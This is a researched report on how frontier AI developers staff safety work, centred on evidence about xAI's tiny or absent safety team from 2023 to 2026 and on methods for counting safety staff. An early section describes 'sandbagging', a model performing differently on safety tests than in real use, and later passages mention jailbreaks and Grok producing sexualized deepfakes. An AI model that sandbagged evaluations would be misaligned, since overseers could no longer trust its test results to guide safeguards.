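# Frontier AI developers without a dedicated safety team, and their use of outside safety advisers

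## What a safety team does and what an outside adviser does

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They differ a good deal in how many people they employ to assess and reduce the harm a model could do, and in how much say those people have. Some developers have had almost nobody in that job, and have pointed instead to an outside adviser or to the idea that safety is everyone's responsibility.

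"Safety" at an AI company covers jobs that have little in common. One person may try to train a model not to deceive its users, while another decides whether to close an account used to make fake nude pictures. The UK government's guide for developers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, lists nine processes. To show who does what, this section groups most of the work into five kinds.

### The kinds of work

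Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developer intends, including when nobody is checking. They produce training methods, tests for deceptive behavior, and many papers. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment team" to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent systems within four years, and VentureBeat reported that the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power. That promise matters as much as the number of researchers, because alignment researchers can do little without running experiments on large models.

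A developer that skips this work can still release a model that looks well behaved, but it has no good way of knowing whether the behavior will hold up outside the test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls one version of this problem "sandbagging", where a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI plans to respond by either finding a way to draw out the model's true ability or assuming a cautious upper limit for it. Both responses require somebody to understand the problem first, and if nobody does, the other tests become less trustworthy too.

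A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's staff start with a threat model, which describes the steps by which a model's ability could lead to the harm, and then set a threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

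Testing starts only after this. Under OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company first runs tests that it can repeat cheaply on every model. These tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, because it would be unsafe to let a model build a real weapon as a test. Further evidence comes from outside testers and from red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get dangerous results out of the model. The UK government says the purpose of such tests is to inform decisions about training, securing and deploying a model.

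A strong score does not prove that a model has reached a threshold, though a weak score can help rule it out. OpenAI also treats any one measurement as a lower bound, because better tools may later reveal more capability in the same model. Someone who knows some biology or computer security therefore has to judge the results.

These tests produce findings that can trigger stronger safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards. If nobody at a developer runs these tests, there is no finding to trigger rules that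 depend on a threshold, and to outsiders this can look the same as a clean result.

After evaluating a model, staff build safeguards against misuse. Without them, anyone with an account can use whatever dangerous capabilities the evaluators found or would have found. Staff build classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers, and investigate what the classifiers flag. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the monitoring around it. The protections include encryption and rules that require more than one person to approve access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

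Product safety and content moderation deal with more ordinary harm, such as harassment, fraud or a chatbot's conversations with children. This work produces usage rules, filters, decisions about accounts and sometimes public reports. OpenAI's *Safety* page, for instance, lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from October 30, 2026. Failures tend to become public quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 some countries had blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because it produced sexualized deepfakes of women.

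Bad as the fake nudes were, they fall well outside what safety frameworks usually mean by severe harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's governance framework, written to meet legal requirements, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A developer could therefore have several hundred moderators and nobody testing whether its models help with weapons, or many testers and no moderators. In both cases it could truthfully claim to have a lot of people working on safety, so a count of safety staff is of little use without a description of the kinds of work included.

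In a release review, someone collects the test results, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and either decides whether to release the model or advises the person who does. At OpenAI, this produces a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The public counterpart is the system card, or model card, a report published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. Without a review, a developer may run all the tests and still release the model on schedule, regardless of the results.

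A model can do harm before it is released to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the safety work by stage. Researchers develop a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Once the company's own staff start to use the model, researchers test its alignment and monitor it closely. At public release, the company adds protections against large-scale misuse. Incident response deals with problems that these measures fail to prevent.

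In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should prepare structured safety documentation even earlier, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. But even the modest version gives a reviewer work to do months before launch, which matters because a reviewer who first hears of a model in its launch week has missed most of the chances to change it.

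### Who does it, and who can stop a model

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The UK government uses the name "responsible capability scaling" for the basic steps: assessing the risks, setting thresholds in advance, committing to specific measures at each one, and being ready to pause if those measures are not in place.

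A framework commits a developer to certain work, so it is worth little without people to do that work. The developer can also change it. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it had specified matching safeguards. Constantin reported that in August 2026, after Astra had come near that level, the company was rewriting the framework. There may be good reasons to revise a document more than a year old, but anyone checking a developer against its own rules has to know which version was in force at the time.

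A safety team is a named group inside a developer whose main job is to find and reduce harm from its models. Safety staff are people who work mainly on safety, whether or not they belong to one team, so a developer can have safety staff without a safety team.

Neither term implies any power. Stop authority is the formal power to delay or block the training, internal use or release of a model. It may cover only one of these, so a person who can hold back a release may have no say over a training run. A respected researcher might persuade a chief executive not to release a model, but that is influence rather than stop authority, because the chief executive is free to ignore the advice.

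An outside safety adviser advises a developer on safety without being a full-time employee. The adviser can question plans, suggest tests, comment on a draft framework and give the leadership unwelcome warnings, which may be easier for someone with a job elsewhere. But one adviser can't do most of the work described above. Classifiers need engineers to maintain them and investigators to follow up on what they flag, and an evaluation of an unreleased model needs access that only the developer can grant. Outside experts have a supporting role in OpenAI's written procedure, where their recommendations, "as available and appropriate", inform the decision alongside those of an internal group.

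Some advisers may be nominal, meaning they have a title but lack the time, access or authority to affect decisions. Calling an adviser nominal requires evidence about that person's role at that company. Part-time work or token pay isn't enough, since a part-time adviser who sees every test result before launch may have considerable influence.

### xAI

Most of the public evidence on such arrangements concerns one company, X.AI. Elon Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and Musk launched it publicly that July. Its website listed one adviser, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. That spring, the center had published a short statement, signed by hundreds of academics and industry leaders, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

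Before Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI, the center's newsletter, which he edited, had warned that a new Musk company would increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety. According to TIME, he then emailed a senior xAI employee to ask how the company planned to approach safety, which led to his recruitment. He thought xAI would become a leading developer anyway and preferred to advise it. He kept his post at the center and took $1 a year and no equity from xAI.

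On February 2, 2026, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it was acquiring xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). Hendrycks's advisory work seems to have ended that autumn. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that the moderator of a New York panel on November 18 introduced Hendrycks as someone who had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Those companies presumably included xAI, but he also had other such roles, including one at Scale AI (Fortune, 2024).

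### Four arrangements

A developer can give a safety team stop authority. For example, a company could require the head of safety's signature before any model is released outside the company, and allow only the board to overrule a refusal. Such a rule is tested when the head of safety refuses to sign after the sales department has announced a release date.

A developer can also have a safety team without that authority. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a body called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group is not quite a safety team, because it is a committee of leaders from across the company, and other staff develop and run the evaluations. It approves the threat models on which the testing is based, but only advises on the release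 of a model.

In dispersed safety work, a developer divides safety tasks among its research and product teams and has no separate safety team. xAI may have worked this way for a time. When Jimmy Ba, one of its twelve founders, left in February 2026, Fortune (2026) described him as having led both research and safety efforts. That joint role is consistent with either dispersed or neglected safety work, though a former employee quoted by The Decoder claimed there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company".

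The most minimal arrangement is an adviser and little or no safety staff. The most likely example is xAI at its launch, which had a dozen founders and a single listed adviser who also ran a nonprofit. The list of names doesn't show whether any of the founders worked mainly on safety at the time.

These descriptions concern formal structure, and a company's practice may be better or worse. A team without stop authority whose advice the leadership always takes could prevent more harm than a team that has the authority but never dares to use it. A company can also change its arrangement within a year, so any description needs a date.

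### What an assessor has to find out

Someone judging a developer has eight questions to answer. The order matters somewhat, because it is hard to tell whether an adviser makes up for missing staff without first knowing how many staff the developer has.

1. Does the developer have a safety team at all, and what evidence is there apart from its own statements?
2. How many safety staff does it have, in which kinds of work, and how does that compare with other developers of its size?
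3. If it relies on an outside adviser, what can that person see, and how much time do they have for it?
4. If it spreads the work across teams, does every task have someone who answers for it, and is that enough to replace a separate team?
5. Who could have stopped a particular release, and did they know about the problem in time?
6. Does the staffing satisfy the law and the developer's own safety framework?
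7. Do developers with few safety staff actually get worse results?
8. Where there is no safety function, what is the least that a developer should set up, and whom should it hire first?

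## Finding out whether a developer has a safety team: xAI from 2023 to 2026

AI developers seldom publish a list of who works on safety, so outsiders usually have to infer from scattered evidence whether a safety team exists. There is a fair amount of evidence about xAI, because many people have left the company and some of them have talked, but some of it conflicts. In October 2026 a company representative referred to a safety team while testifying under oath, three months after a nonprofit's review had found no evidence of a meaningful one.

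### Sources, from the most to the least reliable

This ranking is only for finding out whether a safety team exists and how big it is. It is rough, because a careful newspaper investigation can be better evidence than sworn testimony from someone who knows nothing about the matter.

1. Sworn testimony, and internal documents that a court makes a company hand over. Lying under oath is a crime, and whoever asks the questions can follow up on a vague answer. But the company often chooses which employee to send, and that employee may honestly not know how many people work on safety.

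2. Announcements by staff about their own jobs. Someone who posts that they are leaving as head of safety is an excellent source on who held the job and until when. Such posts rarely reveal how many people the person managed or whether anybody took over.

3. A company's answers to a survey. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular comparison of developers by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, draws partly on a questionnaire with nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Companies have an obvious interest in flattering answers, though former employees can contradict a specific one. A company that doesn't answer at all has shown that it isn't very open, which is not the same as having no staff.

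4. Complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A complaint gives a detailed account from a named person who was there. That person also wants to win, and at this stage nobody has tested the claims. Court filings become more useful later, once the company has to respond and witnesses testify.

5. Press interviews with anonymous employees. These are often the only source for the actual size of a team. The reporters know who the people are, but readers don't, so they can't tell whether two articles rest on the same person or whether that person ever worked near the safety team.

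6. Organization charts. A chart that the chief executive posts is certainly authentic. It usually covers only the top layer of the company, however, and a small safety team could sit inside one of the boxes. A box marked "safety" might equally contain one overworked person.

7. Job postings. They show that somebody at the company wanted to hire, or wanted people to think so, and they don't show that anyone took the job. They are better evidence on the kind of work, because they list duties, and "safety" can mean anything from weapons testing to spam.

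For each item, an assessor should record the period it describes, which may be long before its publication, and the kind of safety work it covers. This resolves many apparent contradictions, since a company can have three safety researchers in June and none the following February. The assessor should then look for the company's reply and consider whether the sources are independent of one another.

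### 2023 to 2025: a very small team

Hardly any evidence exists for the first two years beyond the names of the founders and one adviser, which xAI published at its launch.

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked at xAI from 2024 to September 2025, was the first insider to speak under his own name about the size of its safety staff. He has testified that he built systems used to train and develop Grok (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). In October 2026 he told the New York City Council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training during his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Kim is suing the company, so he has a reason to make the number look small.

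Two other accounts point to about the same number, however. Citing two people, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and of X, Musk's social network, and obtained internal documents. The documents they describe concern other matters, such as the instructions for Grok's flirtatious companion characters, so the figure rests on the two people's word. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment.

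The Post described this team's job as preventing major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon with Grok. Kim spoke of safety training, which could mean teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Kim and the Post may or may not have been describing the same three people. Readers also can't know whether Kim was one of the Post's two sources. If he was, there are two witnesses instead of three.

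Neither number includes X's content moderators or xAI's hundreds of "AI tutors", who labeled Grok's answers to improve them. Counting the tutors as safety staff would be hard to justify, because Siddiqui and colleagues found that some of them were labeling sexual material for part of 2025. A company that wanted to look well staffed could still perhaps describe some of the tutors' work as safety work.

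A public post also suggests that xAI had a safety team but that it was short of people. Field's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* reports that an xAI employee wrote on X, about two weeks after the company released Grok 4 in July 2025, that he was "hiring for our AI safety team". He said the company "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for all stages of development. When somebody asked whether xAI did safety at all, he answered that the company was "working on it".

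The word "our" in the job advertisement suggests that a team already existed, at least in name. The urgent shortage was probably real, since an employee has little reason to advertise one that isn't. If the Post's sources are right that the team had two or three members for most of the year, the July appeal brought in either almost nobody or only replacements for people who left. When Field wrote the article, xAI had not published a system card for Grok 4, so outsiders could not judge the team by its work.

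Safety staff at X, which by then belonged to the same company as xAI, had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with their concerns, two people told the Post. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's count of safety staff, and because it comes from the experience of people who had good reason to look for their counterparts.

According to the Post, a small group of senior leaders who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior had other important responsibilities for preventing widespread harm. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, which is strong evidence that xAI had people in senior safety jobs until then. It isn't clear whether the Post's sources counted the AI safety leader among the team's two or three members. If they did, that leader's departure removed between a third and a half of the team.

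So xAI almost certainly had a safety team in 2025, and it was tiny.

### Early 2026: job postings and a chart without a safety team

In January 2026, after Grok had flooded X with sexualized images of real people, Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI was trying to add people to its AI safety team. It had also posted new safety jobs and an opening for a manager to deal with law enforcement. One of the technical jobs involved building models to find and deal with material that broke the rules, such as spam or content harmful to children. This is product safety and content moderation work, which the scandal had shown to be lacking. A person hired for it would not normally test whether Grok could help somebody make a biological weapon. It is unknown whether xAI filled any of these jobs.

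On February 10, Jimmy Ba, the cofounder in charge of research and safety, announced his departure. One other cofounder and at least six more researchers had left in the preceding weeks, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). On February 11, Musk told the staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" and presented a new organization. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported its four core areas: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to run a software company with AI agents.

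Field (2026) pointed out in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, published in The Verge on February 13, that the chart Musk had shared on X did not include a safety team. The chart's four areas are all products or product lines, so the chart alone is weak evidence that xAI had no safety team. A few safety engineers could have worked under the main Grok model without appearing on the chart.

Two former employees gave Field a more damning account. One, who left earlier in 2026, said that "safety is a dead org at xAI". He said that the company had let the safety team go and that little or no safety review of its models remained, apart from basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. He partly blamed this for Grok's turn toward sexual content. The other, who left before the reorganization, made the "zero safety whatsoever" claim, which covered the image model as well as the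 chatbot. He said that engineers put their changes straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them first.

The two claims don't quite agree, since filters for child abuse material are a safety measure, if a basic one. The second man was plainly angry, and his claim looks like an exaggeration. The first man's claim is more specific, so it is more useful. Both had also complained that xAI was only copying its competitors, so safety wasn't their only grievance. People who leave a company unhappy are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who are content, and nobody who stayed at xAI is on record with a different account of the safety team.

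The first man's account is harder to reconcile with the Post's report that xAI was recruiting for its safety team at about the same time. The most likely explanation is that the company lost or dismissed its few safety staff around the turn of the year and then advertised for new ones after the scandal. Someone who left in January would know about the departures but might not know about the recruiting. The team may also have resigned rather than been "let go", since the three senior people announced their own departures in December, though the practical result would have been much the same.

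Ba's role is also unclear. If he, a cofounder, led safety until February, xAI had someone responsible for it, but the February reporting shows no team under him. Most likely, safety was one of several duties he held while also running research. In that case, his title shows that he was formally responsible for safety but is little evidence of how much safety work was done.

Speaking for xAI at the time, Musk said the reorganization was meant to "improve speed of execution" and had required parting with some people, The Decoder reported. He also answered critics by saying that safety was everyone's job, which does not contradict the claim that xAI lacked a separate team. Together with the chart and the two former employees' accounts, his answer makes it probable that xAI had no working safety team in early February 2026, although the evidence is much weaker than for the small team of 2025.

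The February chart could have been out of date within five weeks, so citing it as a description of xAI today would be a mistake. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only two of the original cofounders were left by mid-March, and that Musk said the company "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up.

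### Devin Kim's lawsuit

On June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX planned to go public, Kim sued xAI and SpaceX. According to Kang, Kim filed the suit in Santa Clara County Superior Court in California. The claims below are Kim's allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them.

Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly about xAI's failure to make safety a priority, particularly with Grok, and that this failure "virtually guaranteed" the company would break the law, in ways ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, gives the most detail. Kim was an early hire in 2024 who rose to a leadership position within months and reported to Ba. He claims that Musk expected the company to test properly for safety, but that Ba flouted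 Musk's instructions and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim asked for. He says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) gives the same account of the planned presentation. Kim accuses the two companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages.

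xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the Reuters report includes no response from Ba.

At the October hearing, Kim also said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He testified that his boss had called AI safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway, and that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. Kang's article is based on a local television report, so some of the wording may have changed, but the substance is clear enough.

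If the claims about Ba are true, the person in charge of safety at xAI was blocking it, which would explain why the company had a safety lead but no visible safety team. In that case, an assessor who accepted Ba's listed role as sufficient evidence of a safety team would have been badly misled.

Kim's account of Musk is hard to reconcile with what Field's second source, an anonymous former employee, said in February. According to Kim's account in the lawsuit, Musk wanted safety testing and a subordinate ignored him. The former employee said that Musk himself was pushing to make Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. Both accounts could be partly right if Musk wanted tests for weapons but no limits on what Grok said, and people in different parts of the company each saw only one of these. Kim or the former employee may also have misjudged what Musk wanted.

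Kim also has interests beyond the money. About a week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, announced that he had become its president. He now works there full time, and publicity about a careless developer helps its cause. But the center had a longstanding tie to xAI through its director, Hendrycks, who was the company's outside adviser, so it was not an obvious place to work for someone with a grudge against xAI. None of this has much bearing on Kim's count of the people he worked with, which a former manager would know and xAI could easily correct.

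### The Future of Life Institute's finding

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade in a new edition of its index. The institute said there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" or of any continuing engagement with existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that could end humanity or permanently cripple it. It advised the company to build a substantial safety team.

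Two or three people might not qualify as "meaningful," so the finding doesn't contradict the Post's figure for 2025. The institute collected evidence only up to June 3, before Kim sued. It had to rely on public material for xAI, which did not return its survey, though Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did. The finding therefore rests partly on xAI not having told anyone about a safety team.

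Still, the institute's comment on xAI doesn't look like a standard response to companies that didn't return the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return it either, but in its summary of recommendations, the institute didn't tell any of them to build a safety team. It criticized them mostly for having no published safety framework.

A more serious problem is that the institute's evidence probably overlaps with the press reports. The Post and The Verge had published their interviews months before June 3. If the reviewers relied on those articles, their finding adds expert judgment but no new witnesses, so it is not separate confirmation.

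### Autumn 2026: the company's side

SpaceX has since claimed progress on safeguards. When it released Grok 4.7 on September 21, it said the model had set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, benchmarks that test how well a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports these results alongside the model's scores in law and chip design.

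This is the best evidence in the company's favor, and it fits with some of the people it tried to recruit in January having arrived. Somebody at SpaceX must have done the work, but it could have been a new safety team or the same engineers who trained the rest of the model. The two benchmarks also measure whether the model refuses, not what it could do if somebody got past the refusals, so good scores don't show that anyone at SpaceX was running dangerous-capability evaluations.

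A more direct statement came from the hearings in New York. In September the City Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, as the merged AI business was then called, to testify on AI safety on October 5. Stan (2026) reported in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to appear under oath. SpaceXAI missed that hearing but sent a witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for global government affairs, to a second one on October 16.

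Julie Menin, the council's Speaker, told Castillo Madrid that Grok had produced a sexualized image of Menin within seconds, and asked how this was possible given the strict controls Grok was supposed to have. Castillo Madrid answered that her safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026), which took the exchange from a council news release.

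Sworn testimony comes first in the ranking above, but this testimony that a safety team exists is still weak evidence. The words "safety team" fall outside the quotation marks in the newspaper's account, so they may be a paraphrase by whoever wrote the release. Castillo Madrid works in government affairs and may have only a vague idea of who does what on the technical side. She was also answering a question about a sexualized image, and SpaceX owns X, which had its own safety teams long before this. She could have meant X's content moderators, in which case her answer would be true but have no bearing on whether anyone tests Grok for weapons risks. Neither The Riverdale Press nor BKReader gives the team's size or names anyone who runs it.

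Castillo Madrid testified at the hearing that she knew nothing about Kim's firing or the concerns he had raised. Kang reported that Menin told reporters afterward she believed this was a lie. A government affairs manager might well not know why an engineer lost his job a year earlier. But it would be odd to prepare for a hearing on AI safety at which Kim was also testifying and not come across a lawsuit that Reuters and Bloomberg had both covered.

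Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, complained that AI companies in general, not only SpaceXAI, had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about matters such as guardrails and whistleblower protection.

SpaceX doesn't appear to have announced a new head of safety, or named any other safety hires, during the autumn. Companies often hire people without announcing it, so this is weak evidence that SpaceX made no such hires. As of late 2026, xAI appears to have some people who deal with safety complaints and some who work on safeguards. Outsiders don't know how many there are, whether they form a team, or whether any of them does alignment research or tests for dangerous capabilities.

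An assessor with any leverage, such as a large customer, could ask xAI who leads the team, how many of its members work on each kind of safety, and which of the jobs advertised in January 2026 the company filled. If Kim's lawsuit doesn't settle first, it may produce better evidence about the earlier years than any interview, because his lawyers can demand staff lists and emails from 2024 and 2025.

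## Counting safety staff and comparing developers

The figure of three safety staff at xAI means little unless other developers' staff are counted in the same way. Few developers give a count. The main figures come from a columnist, a forum post and a questionnaire, and for OpenAI they range from 15 to about 200. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what was counted.

### Rules for counting

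An assessor should count each kind of safety work separately and add the numbers up only afterward, if at all. Which kinds matter depends on the question. Someone worried about biological weapons needs to know how many people run dangerous-capability evaluations and build safeguards against misuse. A school choosing a chatbot will care more about product safety.

Staff with mixed roles are harder to count. Suppose a developer has 20 full-time safety researchers and 40 engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on safety. It has 20 people whose main job is safety, or 30 full-time equivalents if fractions of jobs are added up, and it can truthfully announce that 60 people work on safety. The best headline number is probably 20, with the mixed roles listed next to it, because an engineer with a product deadline can easily drop the safety work. Contractors and outside advisers belong on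 a separate line, with their hours.

When safety staff are counted as a percentage, technical employees are a better denominator than all employees for judging how much of the effort of building models goes into safety. The total includes salespeople, and a company doesn't need more evaluators because it has hired more salespeople. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), by Denain and Hutcheson of the research group Epoch AI, covers the jobs that developers were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's openings, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 18%. Research made up only 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. If the companies fill these jobs, safety staff will probably shrink as a share of all employees even if none of them leave.

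Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have huge businesses outside AI, so when calculating the share of their staff who work on safety, it only makes sense to count staff in the AI division. The same has been true of xAI since SpaceX bought it, because SpaceX also employs rocket engineers.

The number of safety staff sometimes matters more than their percentage of the workforce. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks takes about as much work at a company of 300 people as at one of 3,000. A small developer with two evaluators may have a respectable percentage of its staff working on safety and still not get the tests done.

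### A worked example: xAI in 2025

In March 2025 xAI reportedly had 1,200 employees, of whom 900 labeled data. Three safety staff were 0.25% of the whole company and 1% of the 300 employees who did not label data. Devin Kim testified that there were 200 technical employees, and three is 1.5% of that number.

For a comparison with competitors, 1% is fairer than 0.25%. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for human data work at xAI but no dedicated labeling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which tend to outsource the work or hire for it less visibly. Most of their labelers are therefore probably missing from their employee totals, while xAI's are included. A fair comparison using 0.25% would require adding the competitors' outside labelers to their totals too.

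The number of safety staff is also less definite than it looks. In a questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), xAI listed a three-person team called "AI Safety Engineer" and a one-person "Product Safety" team. The three-person team was responsible for long-term research, safety classifiers and stopping jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules.

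This is better evidence of the team's size than either Kim's testimony or the press interviews. Both xAI and Kim gave the number as three, although xAI had good reason to make it look large and Kim had good reason to make it look small. The fourth person doesn't contradict Kim, who spoke only of safety training.

With that person included, safety staff made up 2% of technical employees. If there were only two safety staff, the lower of the two counts that Siddiqui and colleagues reported, they made up 0.17% of all employees. Honest figures for the same company in the same year could therefore differ by a factor of twelve. A careful assessor would write that xAI had two to four safety staff in 2025, at most one of them in a separate product safety team, and that they made up about 0.7% to 1.3% of employees other than labelers.

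### Olson's tally

Olson (2026) tried to count safety staff at leading AI developers in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March 18. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short online summary of the column, she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Olson calls her figures "a rough estimate".

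Mentat's summary gives about 200 people for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. By subtraction, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. According to Mentat, the counting method is undisclosed and it isn't clear what Olson counted as a safety role. OpenAI's 200 could include people who write policy or handle abusive accounts, or only alignment researchers and evaluators.

The tally still supports the conclusion that safety was the main job of a small minority of staff at these companies. Even if Olson missed half of the safety staff, the true share would be just under 7%. But the tally isn't precise enough to show that a developer with 4% is doing better than one with 3%.

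The xAI figure may also have been out of date. It matches the Post's figure for most of 2025, and Mentat describes it as "reported", so it probably came from the Post. After the winter's departures and recruiting, the correct number for March 2026 could have been zero, or five or six.

None of this would show up in the average. If xAI had no safety staff, the four companies' combined share would still be 3.4%. If Olson included 900 labelers in the total, removing them would raise the combined share only to 3.7% but would quadruple xAI's own share. The average mostly reflects the three companies that employ more safety staff, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about xAI.

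A company could also easily reach the average by reclassifying existing staff. If xAI had classified 40 of its 900 labelers as safety staff in 2025, perhaps because they rated harmful answers, safety staff would have gone from 0.25% to about 3.6% of all employees. An outsider who saw only the percentage could not have detected the reclassification.

### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

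The survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has a fairly good rule for counting safety staff. The institute asked companies to name any teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", describe each team's work and give its approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. Its examples of such research included dangerous-capability evaluations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It also asked companies to count each person once, in that person's main team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research.

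Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, gave a number. It reported a "Safety Center" with "10+" technical staff and described their work as immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. The institute hadn't really asked about that kind of work, so the answer doesn't show that Z.ai had anyone doing longer-term safety research.

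OpenAI named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment, and listed eight subteams and projects under them. It has since reorganized. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, a frontier red team and safeguards, among others. Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. Google DeepMind appears to have left this question blank, though it answered the ones just before and after it.

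A list of team names is of some use because it shows which kinds of work a company recognizes, and outsiders can check the names against published research. But a "team" can be one person, as xAI's product safety team was in 2025. OpenAI's list also mixes subteams with projects, so the same researcher could appear under three of the eight headings.

Z.ai's earlier answers show why it is hard to compare numbers over time. In mid-2025 the company told the Future of Life Institute that the matter was confidential. In the December 2025 edition, the institute published Z.ai's answer as "20~30" for three teams together (evaluation, safety and post-training). By July 2026 the number was "10+", which could still mean 25. Z.ai may have lost half its safety staff, but more likely it stopped counting the post-training team, which at most developers spends much of its time making the model more useful.

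### How the ranking changes

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a September 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the number of technical safety staff at several developers. It uses a narrow definition that excludes researchers who divide their time between safety and general work on language models. The author used an AI search tool to find organizations working on technical safety, then estimated full-time equivalents from their websites. For the big developers, they also looked at research agendas and published work.

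By this method, Anthropic had 40 people, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta's superintelligence safety group 5. xAI isn't on the list. OpenAI ranks first rather than third in Olson's tally, which came six months later and used a different definition of safety staff. In that tally it had about 200 people, more than Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

Hiring can't plausibly explain a jump from 15 to 200 in half a year. Olson may have counted kinds of work that the post leaves out, such as running safeguards. The post's estimate for OpenAI also looks too low, since OpenAI listed seven safety subteams and projects in December 2025, and 15 people would be about two for each. One reader objected that the post's method misses people who work on safety without calling themselves safety researchers, and the author agreed that it wouldn't count a researcher with a mixed role.

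Adding governance staff, who work on policy and rules, changes the order again. The post lists 10 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which brings Google DeepMind to 40, level with Anthropic. But the post has no governance entry for Anthropic, so the two tie only if that missing entry is counted as zero.

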